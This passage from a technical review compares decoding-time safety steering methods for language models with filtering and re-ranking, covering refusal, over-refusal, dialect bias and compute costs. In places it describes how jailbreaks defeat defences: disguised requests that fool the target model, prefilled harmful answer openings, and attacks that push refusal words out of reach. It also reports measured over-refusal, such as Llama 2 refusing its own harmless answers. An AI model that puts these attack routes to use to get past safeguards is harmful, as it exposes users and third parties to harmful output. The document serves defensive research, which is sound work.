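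In AdaCD, the prompted version is meant to refuse everything, so disagreement means that the target model would answer. AdaCD therefore treats disagreement in the opposite way to SSD and SecDecoding, which respond to it by pushing towards refusal.

The table shows refusal rates in per cent. The harmless requests come from XSTest and two similar sets, OR-Bench and OKTest. The last column averages the rates over the three models. Self-CD is the earlier method that contrasts predictions with and without a safety prompt, and here it always steers away from refusal. WildGuard, a language model trained for safety classification, labelled the replies.

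| Method | Harmless, Llama 3 8B | Harmless, Gemma 2 9B | Harmless, Qwen3-8B | Harmful, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32.6 | 41.2 | 14.8 | 99.5 |
| SSD | 72.0 | 40.9 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| Self-CD | 19.9 | 36.5 | 8.7 | 93.1 |
| AdaCD, always adding | 56.6 | 56.2 | 31.3 | 99.8 |
| AdaCD, always subtracting | 10.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 | 97.5 |
| AdaCD | 16.6 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 99.6 |

AdaCD cut false refusals roughly in half on Llama 3 and Qwen3 and by a fifth on Gemma 2, while the models still refused nearly all harmful requests. Choosing the sign case by case helps modestly. Compared with always subtracting, it recovers about two percentage points of refusals on harmful requests and gives up about four on harmless ones. AdaCD also preserved the quality of everyday answers, with a Just-Eval average of 4.49, compared with 4.43 without steering. Self-CD lowered the average to 3.88, so constantly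 pushing a model away from refusal can damage ordinary answers.

The test used plain harmful requests, and the unsteered models already refused more than 99 per cent of them. A disguised request that makes the target model likely to comply would be a much harder case, because the model's predictions would then differ from those under the refusal prompt, and AdaCD would subtract refusals when they are needed. AdaCD relies on the target model to detect harmful requests, so it is better suited to a model that refuses too often than to one that attackers can easily fool.

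### What a broader test found

Most of these papers test a method mainly on the problem it was designed for. Si and colleagues measured a wide range of side effects for eight methods, including ROSE, which subtracts a model's predictions under a reverse prompt from its predictions under a safe one. The table gives results without and with ROSE, in per cent except for MT-Bench. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people from different groups, and a higher score is better.

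| Target model | Harmful requests refused | MMLU | BBQ | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5 → 82.5 | 55.6 → 52.4 | 86.7 → 67.7 | 48.7 → 56.1 | 8.2 → 7.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5 → 99.0 | 23.7 → 22.3 | 46.1 → 42.2 | 31.5 → 34.8 | 7.0 → 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5 → 83.0 | 45.4 → 28.5 | 83.7 → 68.6 | 30.7 → 44.8 | 7.5 → 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 → 70.0 | 63.8 → 48.8 | 94.8 → 86.7 | 41.1 → 53.1 | 9.0 → 8.3 |

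ROSE made all four models more accurate on TruthfulQA and less accurate on BBQ. Its effect on open-ended answers was mixed. Si and colleagues found that methods acting on the output generally do little damage, but this fits DoLa, the other such method they tested, much better than ROSE. DoLa contrasts a model's later layers with its earlier ones and uses neither a safe nor an unsafe version of the model.

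Much of the MMLU loss may come from the safe prompt rather than the subtraction. Llama 2's standard safety prompt, used alone, lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B to 28.4 per cent, practically the same score as with ROSE. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the prompt lowered the score to 55.7 per cent, a drop about half as large as ROSE's. The Llama 2 figures mean little, since that model scored no better than guessing even without steering.

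Unexpectedly, both Llama 3.1 models refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE. Si and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe responses are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3. If the model refuses even under the reverse prompt, its "unsafe" predictions are full of refusal words, and subtracting them makes refusals less likely. Reverse prompts may therefore be least effective on models with the best safety training. ROSE still helped Llama 3.1 8B under two kinds of attack, cutting their success rates from 58 to 14 per cent and from 71 to 21.5 per cent.

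ROSE caused little over-refusal on Mistral 7B. It raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused from 9 to 12 per cent, whereas the standard safety prompt alone raised it to 23 per cent. Refusals were identified by phrase matching.

### Dialects and mentions of minorities

The methods for toxic text rarely involve refusals, but they can make a model worse at continuing harmless text written by or about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues showed this early on in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They gave language models prompts in different dialects and with mentions of different groups, then assessed the quality of the continuations with automatic measures and human raters. Detoxification techniques of the time, among which they include PPLM and GeDi, made the models less useful on African American English and on text that mentioned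 minority identities. The researchers attribute this to the techniques exploiting misleading correlations in toxicity data sets.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) collects evidence of such correlations. It cites a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was the labelling, since annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter data sets. Words for identities can also mislead a classifier if they appear mostly in abusive training examples.

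A pair of models trained on such labels would learn the same associations. If a harmless dialect word is twice as likely under the unsafe model as under the safe one, steering at a strength of 2 cuts its weight to a quarter, even in a friendly sentence. Subtraction cancels only what the two training sets have in common, and here they differ in dialect. This may also help explain why self-detoxification halved GPT-2's mentions of minority groups, although some of those mentions were surely abusive.

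*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that suppressing a dialect is itself a harm. The paper acknowledges that a model restricted to standard English can't imitate a community to deceive it or profit from its language, but argues that the restriction repeats a long history of treating minority varieties as incorrect.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports a related problem: bias against African American Language in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. A safe model trained with such scores could carry the bias into steering. The tests of SafeDecoding, SSD, SecDecoding and AdaCD did not compare dialects, so how much this affects current chat models is unknown. XSTest would probably not reveal the bias, because a model can answer every request and still give some speakers worse answers.

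## What does it cost in memory and time?

Two small helper models use little memory compared with a large target model, but they can slow generation far more than you would expect from their size. In published tests, steering every token with two extra models took roughly 1.5 to 3.6 times as long as ordinary generation. Steering only the first two tokens added 3 to 7 per cent to generation time. Some recent methods run faster than the plain target model, but only because they also use the safe model to speed up generation, and a developer could get that speedup without steering.

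### Memory

At 16-bit precision, every parameter takes two bytes. A target model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 GB. Two 1-billion-parameter helper models add 4 GB in total, or about 3 per cent. Two helpers of the target's size triple the total to 420 GB.

Each model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. The models can't share a cache, because the results depend on each model's weights. Suppose the target has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, while a small helper has 16 layers and stores 1,024. An 8,000-token conversation then takes up 2.6 GB in the target's cache and 0.26 GB in each helper's.

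| Models in memory | Weights | Cache for 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter target alone | 140 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Target and two small helpers | 144 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Target and two helpers of its own size | 420 GB | 7.9 GB |
| Target, also run with an adapter or prefix | just over 140 GB | 5.2 GB |

The cache matters because one machine usually serves many people at once. With 160 GB of memory, the target alone would leave 20 GB free, enough for seven such conversations. Adding the small helpers would leave 16 GB, and each conversation would need more memory, so only five would fit. The helpers would therefore increase the weights by 3 per cent but cut the number of users by more than a quarter. The loss would be smaller on a machine with more spare memory. The software can also free memory by deleting the helpers' caches once steering ends.

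### Time when every token is steered

To produce each token, every model must run a forward pass, passing the text through its layers to get the next-token probabilities. If one machine runs the models in sequence, their times add up. If each model has its own hardware, the user waits only for the slowest model, but the developer pays for the extra hardware.

In the DExperts experiments, steering took longer than it would have if the time for a pass were proportional to the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens on a single graphics processor, with GPT-2 Large as the target.

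| Method | Seconds per continuation | Measured slowdown | Slowdown expected from parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.094 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.186 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 0.240 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| DExperts, unsafe model only | 0.248 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.334 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 | |

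The small pair does worst compared with the guess. One likely reason is that a small model must still run its layers one at a time, and the smallest GPT-2 has about a sixth of GPT-2 Large's parameters but a third of its layers. Combining three sets of predictions over the whole vocabulary also takes time, however small the helpers are.

At the measured speeds, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts would take about 6.5 hours with plain GPT-2, 23 hours with the large DExperts pair and 73 days with PPLM.

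The slowdown is even more out of proportion to the size of the added models when the target is larger. Wang and colleagues used their method, SecDecoding, to steer Qwen2-72B with two models of 1.5 billion parameters each. The pair has about 4 per cent as many parameters as the target, but speed fell from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second, so each token took almost 50 per cent longer. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, speed fell from 7.2 to 2.3 tokens per second, so each token took more than three times as long.

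Steering may not account for all of the slowdown on Llama 3. Two other defences in the same test, which only add text to the prompt, ran at full speed on Qwen2 but at 57 and 64 per cent of full speed on Llama 3. Perhaps they produced short refusals on Llama 3, so the time spent reading the prompt was spread over fewer tokens. The Qwen2 figures are probably a better guide to how much steering slows a model.

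### Steering only the opening

SafeDecoding avoids most of the extra time by steering only the first two tokens. On a mix of attack prompts and harmless ones, Xu and colleagues found that it increased the average time per token by 7 per cent on Vicuna and 3 per cent on Llama 2.

This overhead is about what one would expect. If 2 tokens in a 100-token reply are steered and each takes twice as long, the reply takes as long as 102 ordinary tokens. The safe copy must also read the prompt before it can predict anything, so steering adds proportionally more time when the prompt is a long document and the answer is one line.

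SecDecoding reports a larger slowdown for SafeDecoding. Time per token rose by 19 per cent on Qwen2-72B and to 2.4 times normal on Llama 3 70B. Steering only the opening of each reply could hardly slow Llama 3 that much unless the replies were extremely short. The same doubts apply to this figure as to the paper's other Llama measurements.

### Adapters and prefixes

SafeDecoding's safe copy doesn't need a second full set of weights. Xu and colleagues trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If $W$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted model uses

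$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is small. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, while $W$ has 16.8 million. The software can keep one copy of $W$ in memory and apply the correction only when it needs the safe model's predictions.

DetoxiGen needs even less memory because it uses a learned prefix to turn the target model into its own unsafe model. For GPT-2 Large, the prefix contains 128,000 numbers, which take up about a quarter of a megabyte at 16-bit precision, compared with 1.5 GB for the model.

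Sharing weights saves memory but not computation, since the model still has to process the text twice, with a separate cache for each version. However, the software can run both versions in one batch. A machine serving one user spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and batching lets it fetch them once for both versions. On a busy machine that already handles large batches, the second version uses capacity that could have served another user.

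A developer may therefore have to choose between saving memory and saving time. Niu and colleagues recommend a smaller unsafe model when speed matters more than memory. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, putting the prefix on the 7-billion-parameter version would add 14 GB of weights, but each extra pass would use a tenth as many parameters. The smaller model may also make the output less safe, because a prefix on the target model itself generally removed more toxicity in their tests. They didn't publish timings for either arrangement.

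### Using the safe model to draft text

Speculative decoding can recover much of the lost time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. Checking five tokens together takes the large model little longer than producing one, because it loads its weights only once. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check and replaces that one with its own token.

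If each drafted token passes with probability $a$, independently of the others, and the small model drafts $\gamma$ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens gained per check is

$$\frac{1 - a^{\gamma+1}}{1 - a}$$

With four drafted tokens and a pass rate of 0.8, this comes to 3.4 tokens. With a pass rate of 0.5, it is 1.9.

In a steered system the safe model can do the drafting, since it has to process the text anyway. The drafted tokens must then pass a check against the steered probabilities, not the target model's own. With greedy decoding, a token passes if it is the most likely one after steering. With sampling, the method accepts a token with probability

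$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tilde P(v)}{P^+(v)}\right)$$

where $\tilde P$ is the steered distribution and $P^+$ is the safe model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to $\tilde P - P^+$, ignoring negative values. The output then follows the steered distribution exactly, so drafting doesn't weaken the steering.

Suppose a pass through either helper takes 5 per cent as long as a pass through the target. Drafting four tokens takes 0.2 units of time, the target's check takes 1, and the unsafe model's pass over the same tokens takes 0.05. At a pass rate of 0.8, the system produces 3.4 tokens in 1.25 units, about 2.7 times as many as the target model would produce alone. Without steering, the same drafter would give a speedup of 2.8, so steering would slow generation only slightly. At a pass rate of 0.5, the speedup with steering falls to about 1.6.

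With speculative decoding, SecDecoding generated 5.6 tokens per second on Qwen2-72B and 7.2 on Llama 3 70B. Wang and colleagues describe this as a speedup of 1 to 1.5 times, because the unsteered models ran at 3.7 and 7.2. But they didn't test the unsteered models with speculative decoding, so the results show only that it can make up for the time steering adds. If speculative decoding alone would make Qwen2-72B more than 1.5 times as fast, steering still slows it down. On Llama 3, any speedup from speculative decoding alone would mean that steering slows the model.

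The published algorithm also returns only the drafted tokens that pass, without replacing the first one that fails. If the first token failed every time, the system would never write anything. The claim that drafting leaves the output unchanged holds only if the algorithm includes the usual replacement step, as the working software presumably does.

SSD, which decides how cautious to be by checking how well drafted tokens match accepted ones, needs only one helper model. Wang and colleagues measured its time per token at 0.92 times normal on Vicuna, 0.89 on Llama 2 7B and 0.71 on Llama 2 13B, where it produces about 1.4 times as many tokens per second. The speedup probably grows with the size of the target model because the same 1.1-billion-parameter drafter adds relatively less computation, but they tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters. They compared SSD only with unsteered models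 that had no drafter.

SSD's speed should vary with the request. When the safe model and the combined prediction disagree, SSD discards more of the draft and runs the large model more often. Switching to the cautious mode gives the safe model more weight, so SSD should again accept more of its tokens. The published averages combine harmful and harmless requests, so they don't show how large this effect is.

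### When the vocabularies differ

All these calculations require the models to share a vocabulary. A token's number depends on the vocabulary, so token 500 may be "cannot" in one model and part of a surname in another, and adding their logits position by position would be meaningless. An adapter or prefix on the target model avoids the problem, as does a smaller model from the same family, if one exists.

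Niu and colleagues suggest steering only the tokens that two vocabularies share, but leave this for future work. For SecDecoding, Wang and colleagues tried converting each of the helper's tokens into text, splitting that text into the target's tokens, and distributing the original token's probability among them.

This translation can distort the helper's probabilities. Suppose the helper gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6, and the target writes that word as "can" followed by "not". If the method splits the probability evenly, each piece gets 0.3. But "not" makes no sense as the next token, and "can" could just as well begin "can help". SecDecoding still worked with helpers from another model family in most tests, but Wang and colleagues did not report how long the translation took.

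AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, June 2026), which uses no unsafe model, handles the problem more cautiously. It translates each of the safe model's 50 most likely tokens into the target model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, its score is the average of its probabilities under the two models. The standard version drops tokens that would need several pieces, about 12 per cent of them when the models come from different families.

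The method steers the first six tokens of three alternative replies, then lets the target model finish each one on its own. A small language model then picks the safest of the three. Because this last step is re-ranking, the results don't measure steering alone.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the safe model, AlignBeam raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 17.5 to 94.4 per cent for an untuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.4 to 87.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Both results come from phrase matching. The method had much less effect on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, where the 8B model's refusal rate rose only from 13.3 to 19.7 per cent. The same model's over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.6 to 40.0 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but Chawla and colleagues measured this in a lighter mode, with one reply and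 a more permissive prompt for the safe model.

With three replies, AlignBeam took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unsteered model, and the average Llama 3.1 8B response took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. Finishing the three replies accounted for about 69 per cent of the time. A version with one reply and three steered tokens took about twice as long as the unsteered model and kept roughly 80 per cent of the safety gain.

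The steered part is also surprisingly slow. Adding five more tokens to each of three replies took about 30 per cent of the total time, or 5 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. That is about a third of a second per token, while the unsteered model could write 150 tokens in 3.3 seconds. Chawla and colleagues mention reusing cached context only for the final stage, so the software may be processing the whole prompt again for every steered token. If so, better software could make AlignBeam much faster.

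Translation doesn't solve every mismatch between model families. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examines the special token that ends a reply. It uses BlendIn, which mixes the target's next-token probabilities with those of a better-aligned guide model. When Qwen3-8B guided Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, accuracy on school problems fell from 79.0 to 27.7 per cent. In 84.8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had written the correct number but kept going, and the scoring program took a later number.

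Accuracy was 76.5 per cent with a guide from the target's own family and 76.1 per cent with a Llama guide, even though the Llama guide suppressed the ending as often as Qwen3 did, in 99 per cent of replies. A developer would have to test each pair to know how much harm it does. Unnecessary text also makes replies take longer, which tokens per second doesn't measure, since a model can write at full speed and still take twice as long to finish.

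### Calling a second model less often

Calling the second model only once or twice per reply can also save time. In August 2026, Gan and colleagues compared three methods that use a guide model, on 50 programming requests handled one at a time. CREST, their own method, uses the guide to compute a safer direction for the target's internal state. Nudging uses the guide to choose a token whenever the target is uncertain.

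| Method | Seconds per request | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| CREST | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| BlendIn | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Nudging | 31.5 | 7.0 |

CREST runs the guide at most twice per request, and not at all if the target's first few tokens look safe. Gan and colleagues attribute the differences in speed to the number of model calls, but the time per call also matters. Nudging called its guide about 31 times per request, and each round added almost 0.9 seconds. BlendIn called the target about 270 times and was still much faster.

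The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much memory and time steering with a safe and an unsafe model would take, because none of the three methods subtracts an unsafe model. CREST also ran on different software from the other two. Each slowdown is measured against the plain target on the same software to allow for this, but it still depends on how well each program manages its calls. CREST doesn't save memory, because it keeps the guide loaded and adds a 57 MB file. In this domain it reduced the share of insecure code only modestly, from 18 to 14 per cent.

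### Access to the probabilities

Whoever runs the target model can read all its token probabilities, but an outside customer often can't. Steering from outside requires a service that returns these probabilities and lets the customer choose the next token. It doesn't require the model's weights, which CREST would need in order to change the internal state.

Steering is more limited when only the most likely tokens' probabilities are available. Liu and colleagues had probabilities for the top 100 tokens when they steered GPT-3, but Wang and colleagues had only the top five for GPT-3.5. If an attack has pushed every refusal word out of the top five, steering can only choose among tokens that comply with the request.

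Steering through such a service is also wasteful, because the customer has to send a new request for every steered token. For a 500-token prompt and a 300-token reply, the service would receive about 195,000 input tokens instead of 500, unless it stored the earlier text between requests. Steering two tokens would need only two extra requests, if the service lets customers write the start of a reply and have the model continue it. Attackers use the same feature to supply the opening of a harmful answer, so a provider that disables it for safety also prevents this kind of steering.

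## How does it compare with filtering and re-ranking?

Filtering and re-ranking work best when a model already writes mostly acceptable text. Steering works better when acceptable answers are rare, for example under attack, because it can make an unlikely refusal likely. Steering does better in most published comparisons, but the filters used in them are weak, so the results don't show that it beats a well-trained classifier.

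### What the alternatives do

An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. If either finds a problem, the user gets a fixed refusal. Filtering adds one classifier pass, and the classifier can be much smaller than the target model. An output filter that runs only on the finished text also delays the reply.

In re-ranking, or best-of-n, the model writes n complete answers and a scorer picks the best one. This takes n times as much computation as writing one answer, although the model can write them in parallel. The user sees nothing until all n are finished.

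Filtering and re-ranking need only the target model's text. They don't need its token probabilities or a helper model with the same vocabulary, so a developer can use them with almost any model.

Khalatbari and colleagues object that a filter replaces toxic replies with an off-topic template, which defeats the purpose of a chatbot meant to hold a natural conversation. They add that it can be hard to find a relevant reply by re-ranking when the user's message is toxic.

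### A worked comparison

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are toxic. If it writes four answers, the chance that all are toxic is $0.05^4$, or about 6 in a million, so the scorer nearly always has a non-toxic answer to choose. If an abusive prompt makes 90 per cent of answers toxic, the chance that all four are toxic rises to $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent, and in those cases re-ranking can only select a toxic answer.

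The table shows how often the user would receive a toxic answer.

| Method | If 5% of answers are toxic | If 90% of answers are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no defence | 5% | 90% |
| Filter that misses a tenth of toxic answers | 0.5% | 9% |
| Best of four, perfect scorer | 0.0006% | 66% |
| Best of four, scorer that misses a tenth | 0.5% | 70% |

The filter does better than re-ranking on the abusive prompt because it can return no answer, and it blocks 81 per cent of the answers. Blocking is fine if the request was harmful, but not if the user was only quoting an insult and wanted help with a reply.

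The 6-in-a-million figure depends on a perfect scorer. In the last row, the scorer misses a tenth of toxic answers and rates them as highly as clean ones. Drawing more answers doesn't correct this kind of error, so re-ranking does no better than the filter when 5 per cent of answers are toxic.

The calculation also assumes that the four answers are independent. An average of 5 per cent could mean that one prompt in twenty always produces toxic text and the others never do. Best of four would then fail 5 per cent of the time, as often as a single answer.

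The figures in the table are for a filter that never blocks a harmless answer. If 5 per cent of answers were toxic and the filter also blocked 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about one in six blocked answers would be harmless.

A filter can also keep drawing answers until one passes. This multiplies the probability of each complete answer by its chance of passing, then normalises. Steering approximates the same kind of whole-text reweighting one token at a time. On the abusive prompt, the filter would draw 5.3 answers on average before accepting one, and the accepted answer would still be toxic 47 per cent of the time. Steering would give the same result with a single answer if it made every toxic answer a tenth as likely relative to clean ones.

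SafeDecoding had a much larger effect than that. On Vicuna, it lowered the average attack success rate from 83 to 4 per cent. The odds of a harmful answer fell more than a hundredfold, from about 5 to 1 in favour to about 26 to 1 against.

### How far re-ranking can move a model

Best-of-n changes a model's behaviour by a limited amount. If the original model and the best-of-n procedure are treated as two distributions over complete answers, then

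$$D_{KL}(\text{best of } n \parallel \text{original}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking answers by score. Let $v$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $n v^{n-1}$, since the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

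$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The calculation assumes that each possible answer has a negligible probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) covers real models, where some answers are common enough to appear more than once, so the divergence can be smaller than the formula gives. At the extreme, a model that always gives the same reply has a divergence of zero however many times it is sampled.

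The bound for a whole answer, however long, is 0.64 nats when re-ranking chooses from four answers and 2.93 when it chooses from fifty. In the three-word example from the section on the arithmetic, steering at a strength of 1 produced a divergence of 0.18 nats on a single word, and the divergences of successive words add up. Re-ranking therefore alters the target model's output less, and it returns only text that the target model wrote unaided.

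Best-of-n's limited effect on the model's output also makes it weak against attacks. It can make any answer at most n times as likely as before, because the answer has only n chances to appear. If a model under attack refuses once in a thousand replies, best-of-four can raise that to at most four in a thousand, even with a perfect scorer.

Steering has no such limit. In the invented SafeDecoding example, steering raised the combined probability of the words that open a refusal from 0.2 to 1. If the first word settles whether the model refuses, best of four would return a refusal 59 per cent of the time.

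### Early tests on toxic text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a mixture of filtering and re-ranking on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The system samples up to four continuations, one at a time, and scores each with a toxicity classifier. It returns the first one that scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none does.

Stopping early saves a lot of computing. The system writes an average of 1.05 continuations if the classifier rejects 5 per cent of them, and 3.4 if it rejects 90 per cent.

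The table shows toxicity probability over 25 final continuations, as scored by Perspective API. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier for the filter so that Perspective API would not both select the continuations and score them. PPLM ran on fewer prompts because it is slow.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
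| Strictly filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Up to four tries | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM and up to four tries | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Filtered training data and up to four tries | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Re-ranking did better than either PPLM or filtering the training data and, as expected from the arithmetic, did much better on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. But it fell far short of the ideal result. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.44 would mean that 2.3 per cent of single continuations were toxic. With four independent tries and a perfect scorer, re-ranking would reduce that to about 3 in ten million. The measured toxicity probability of 0.05 corresponds to about 2 in a thousand.

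Some of this gap comes from riskier prompts, and some from disagreement between the two classifiers. Human raters found that after strong detoxification, most of the text with a Perspective score above 0.75 wasn't toxic. Among the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on strictly filtered data, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay".

DExperts cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large by about 75 per cent on non-toxic prompts, compared with 89 per cent for this filter. The models and the versions of Perspective API were different, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. Still, trying again seems from these figures to have been a serious alternative to steering, and the DExperts comparison didn't include it.

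Welbl and colleagues also prove that filtering cannot raise a model's average loss per token by more than

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lowest rate at which the filter accepts text and $n$ is the length of the document in tokens. Loss here is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to real text. If the filter always accepts at least a quarter of the text, the increase for a 100-token document is at most 0.014.

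They treat this as a warning, because the bound would hold even for a classifier that flagged every mention of a female actor. A small loss doesn't show that filtering is fair, so a developer still has to check what it removes.

### Scoring each word, or each block of words

A scorer can also guide the model while it writes. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a small GPT-2 to predict how toxic people would find a text. For each of the target model's $k$ most likely next tokens, the small model scores the text so far followed by that token. That token's logit $z$ then becomes $z + \beta\rho$, where $\rho$ is the score, from 0 (most toxic) to 1 (least toxic), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. RAD replaces the safe and unsafe models with one model that scores text directly.

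When Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' outputs in mid-2023, GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.257 without steering, 0.055 with GeDi and 0.021 with DExperts. RAD reached 0.005 with $k = 20$ and $\beta = 100$.

RAD's advantage in fluency is less certain. In the published comparison, RAD has a perplexity of 13.7 and DExperts has 32.4. But the DExperts figure matches the one from the 2021 experiment, where unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 25.5. The RAD paper lists unsteered GPT-2 at 11.3. Relative to those baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by 27 per cent and RAD by 21 per cent.

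Scoring 20 candidates at every step takes about as much computing as running a pair of models. Deng and Raffel estimate that with GPT-2 Large as the target, RAD needs 3.4 times as much computing as ordinary generation and DExperts 3.0 times. With a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, both add only 2 or 3 per cent, because the helper models are tiny compared with the target. These estimates count arithmetic operations, and steering has been considerably slower when timed than such counts suggest.

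RAD, the scorer, also did better than DExperts in a newer test. In the low-temperature experiment by Saglam and Kalogerias, DExperts barely changed GPT-2's text, whereas with RAD at $\beta = 100$ only 4.6 per cent of prompts led to toxic text.

Best-of-n would also work poorly at that temperature because the samples differ so little. For unsteered GPT-2, the most toxic of three continuations scored 0.591 on average, not far above the mean of 0.495 for all three. The test didn't include best-of-n, though it would have been a natural comparison for the paper's own method, TIDE, which scores many trial continuations for each prompt and takes up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

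*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* compares guiding a model as it writes with best-of-n. Its scorer estimates how good the finished answer will be if the target model continues from the current point. One version of the method uses this estimate to adjust the choice of each token. The other writes several candidate blocks of up to 32 tokens, keeps the best one and continues from there.

When the goal was to write longer replies, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did as well as choosing among 50 complete answers, while generating only as many tokens as 6 answers. The KL formula helps explain this. For a 96-token answer in three blocks, the bound is three times the value for 6 candidates, or 2.87 nats, almost the same as the 2.93 nats for 50 complete answers.

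The results were different for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adjusting every token gave little improvement over the competing methods. Choosing among blocks gave a substantial improvement, but neither version matched best-of-n. Larger blocks worked better than smaller ones.

Unfinished answers are probably hard to judge. Even on complete answers, the paper's scorers agreed with human preferences only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for an ordinary reward model. The experiments used small versions of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model, and did not test a pair of safe and unsafe models, but a log-ratio between two such models also has to judge unfinished answers.

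### Steering against filters on chat models

The steering papers mostly compare their methods with two simple filters. A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are statistically unlike ordinary writing. Self-examination uses the target model to classify its own answer, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it is classified as harmful.

The table shows average attack success rates in per cent. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on the first two models, using six attacks. Wang and colleagues tested SecDecoding, which steers with two small models, on the other four models in the table, using seven attacks.

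| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Self-examination | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83 | 67 | 24 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 68 | 56 | 40 | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88 | 80 | 50 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63 | 52 | 32 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90 | 77 | 55 | 12 |

The perplexity filter stops almost all of one kind of attack, whose prompts contain strings that nobody would normally write, but it does almost nothing against attacks in fluent language. The filter needs very little computation. Xu and colleagues measured a time per token 12 per cent below normal, perhaps because blocked prompts need no real answer.

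Self-examination is a better filter, but it depends on the target model's judgment. On Vicuna, it removed about 70 per cent of the successful attacks and barely affected ordinary answers, lowering the MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 6.48. On Llama 2, the score fell from 6.38 to 1.31, while SafeDecoding kept it at 6.07. Llama 2 evidently judged many of its own harmless answers to be harmful, so users would have repeatedly received the same refusal.

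Developers of uncensored models, by contrast, remove much of the training that would help the models recognise a harmful answer, so it's no surprise that half of the attacks on the uncensored Qwen2-72B still succeeded.

Self-examination also slows generation, increasing the time per token by 18 per cent on Vicuna and 45 per cent on Llama 2, compared with 7 and 3 per cent for SafeDecoding. On Qwen2-72B, it ran at 2.6 tokens per second, about as slow as SecDecoding without speculative decoding.

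In these tests, steering beats a model's judgment of its own answers. Neither table of attack results includes a separate classifier trained to recognise harmful text, which a developer would be more likely to use. To match SafeDecoding on Vicuna, such a classifier would have to catch about 95 per cent of the harmful answers. Wang and colleagues also leave self-examination out of their helpfulness results, so the SecDecoding comparison covers only safety and speed.

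### Classifiers in deployed products

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes trained filters built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they protect. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the filters increased the refusal rate by 0.38 per cent, or about 19 conversations if that means percentage points. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since real traffic includes some harmful requests. The filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent, assuming the set-up reuses earlier computation.

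That is more than SafeDecoding adds by steering two tokens, but less than most methods add by steering every token. The low refusal rate also shows that Llama 2's collapse under self-examination isn't typical of filters.

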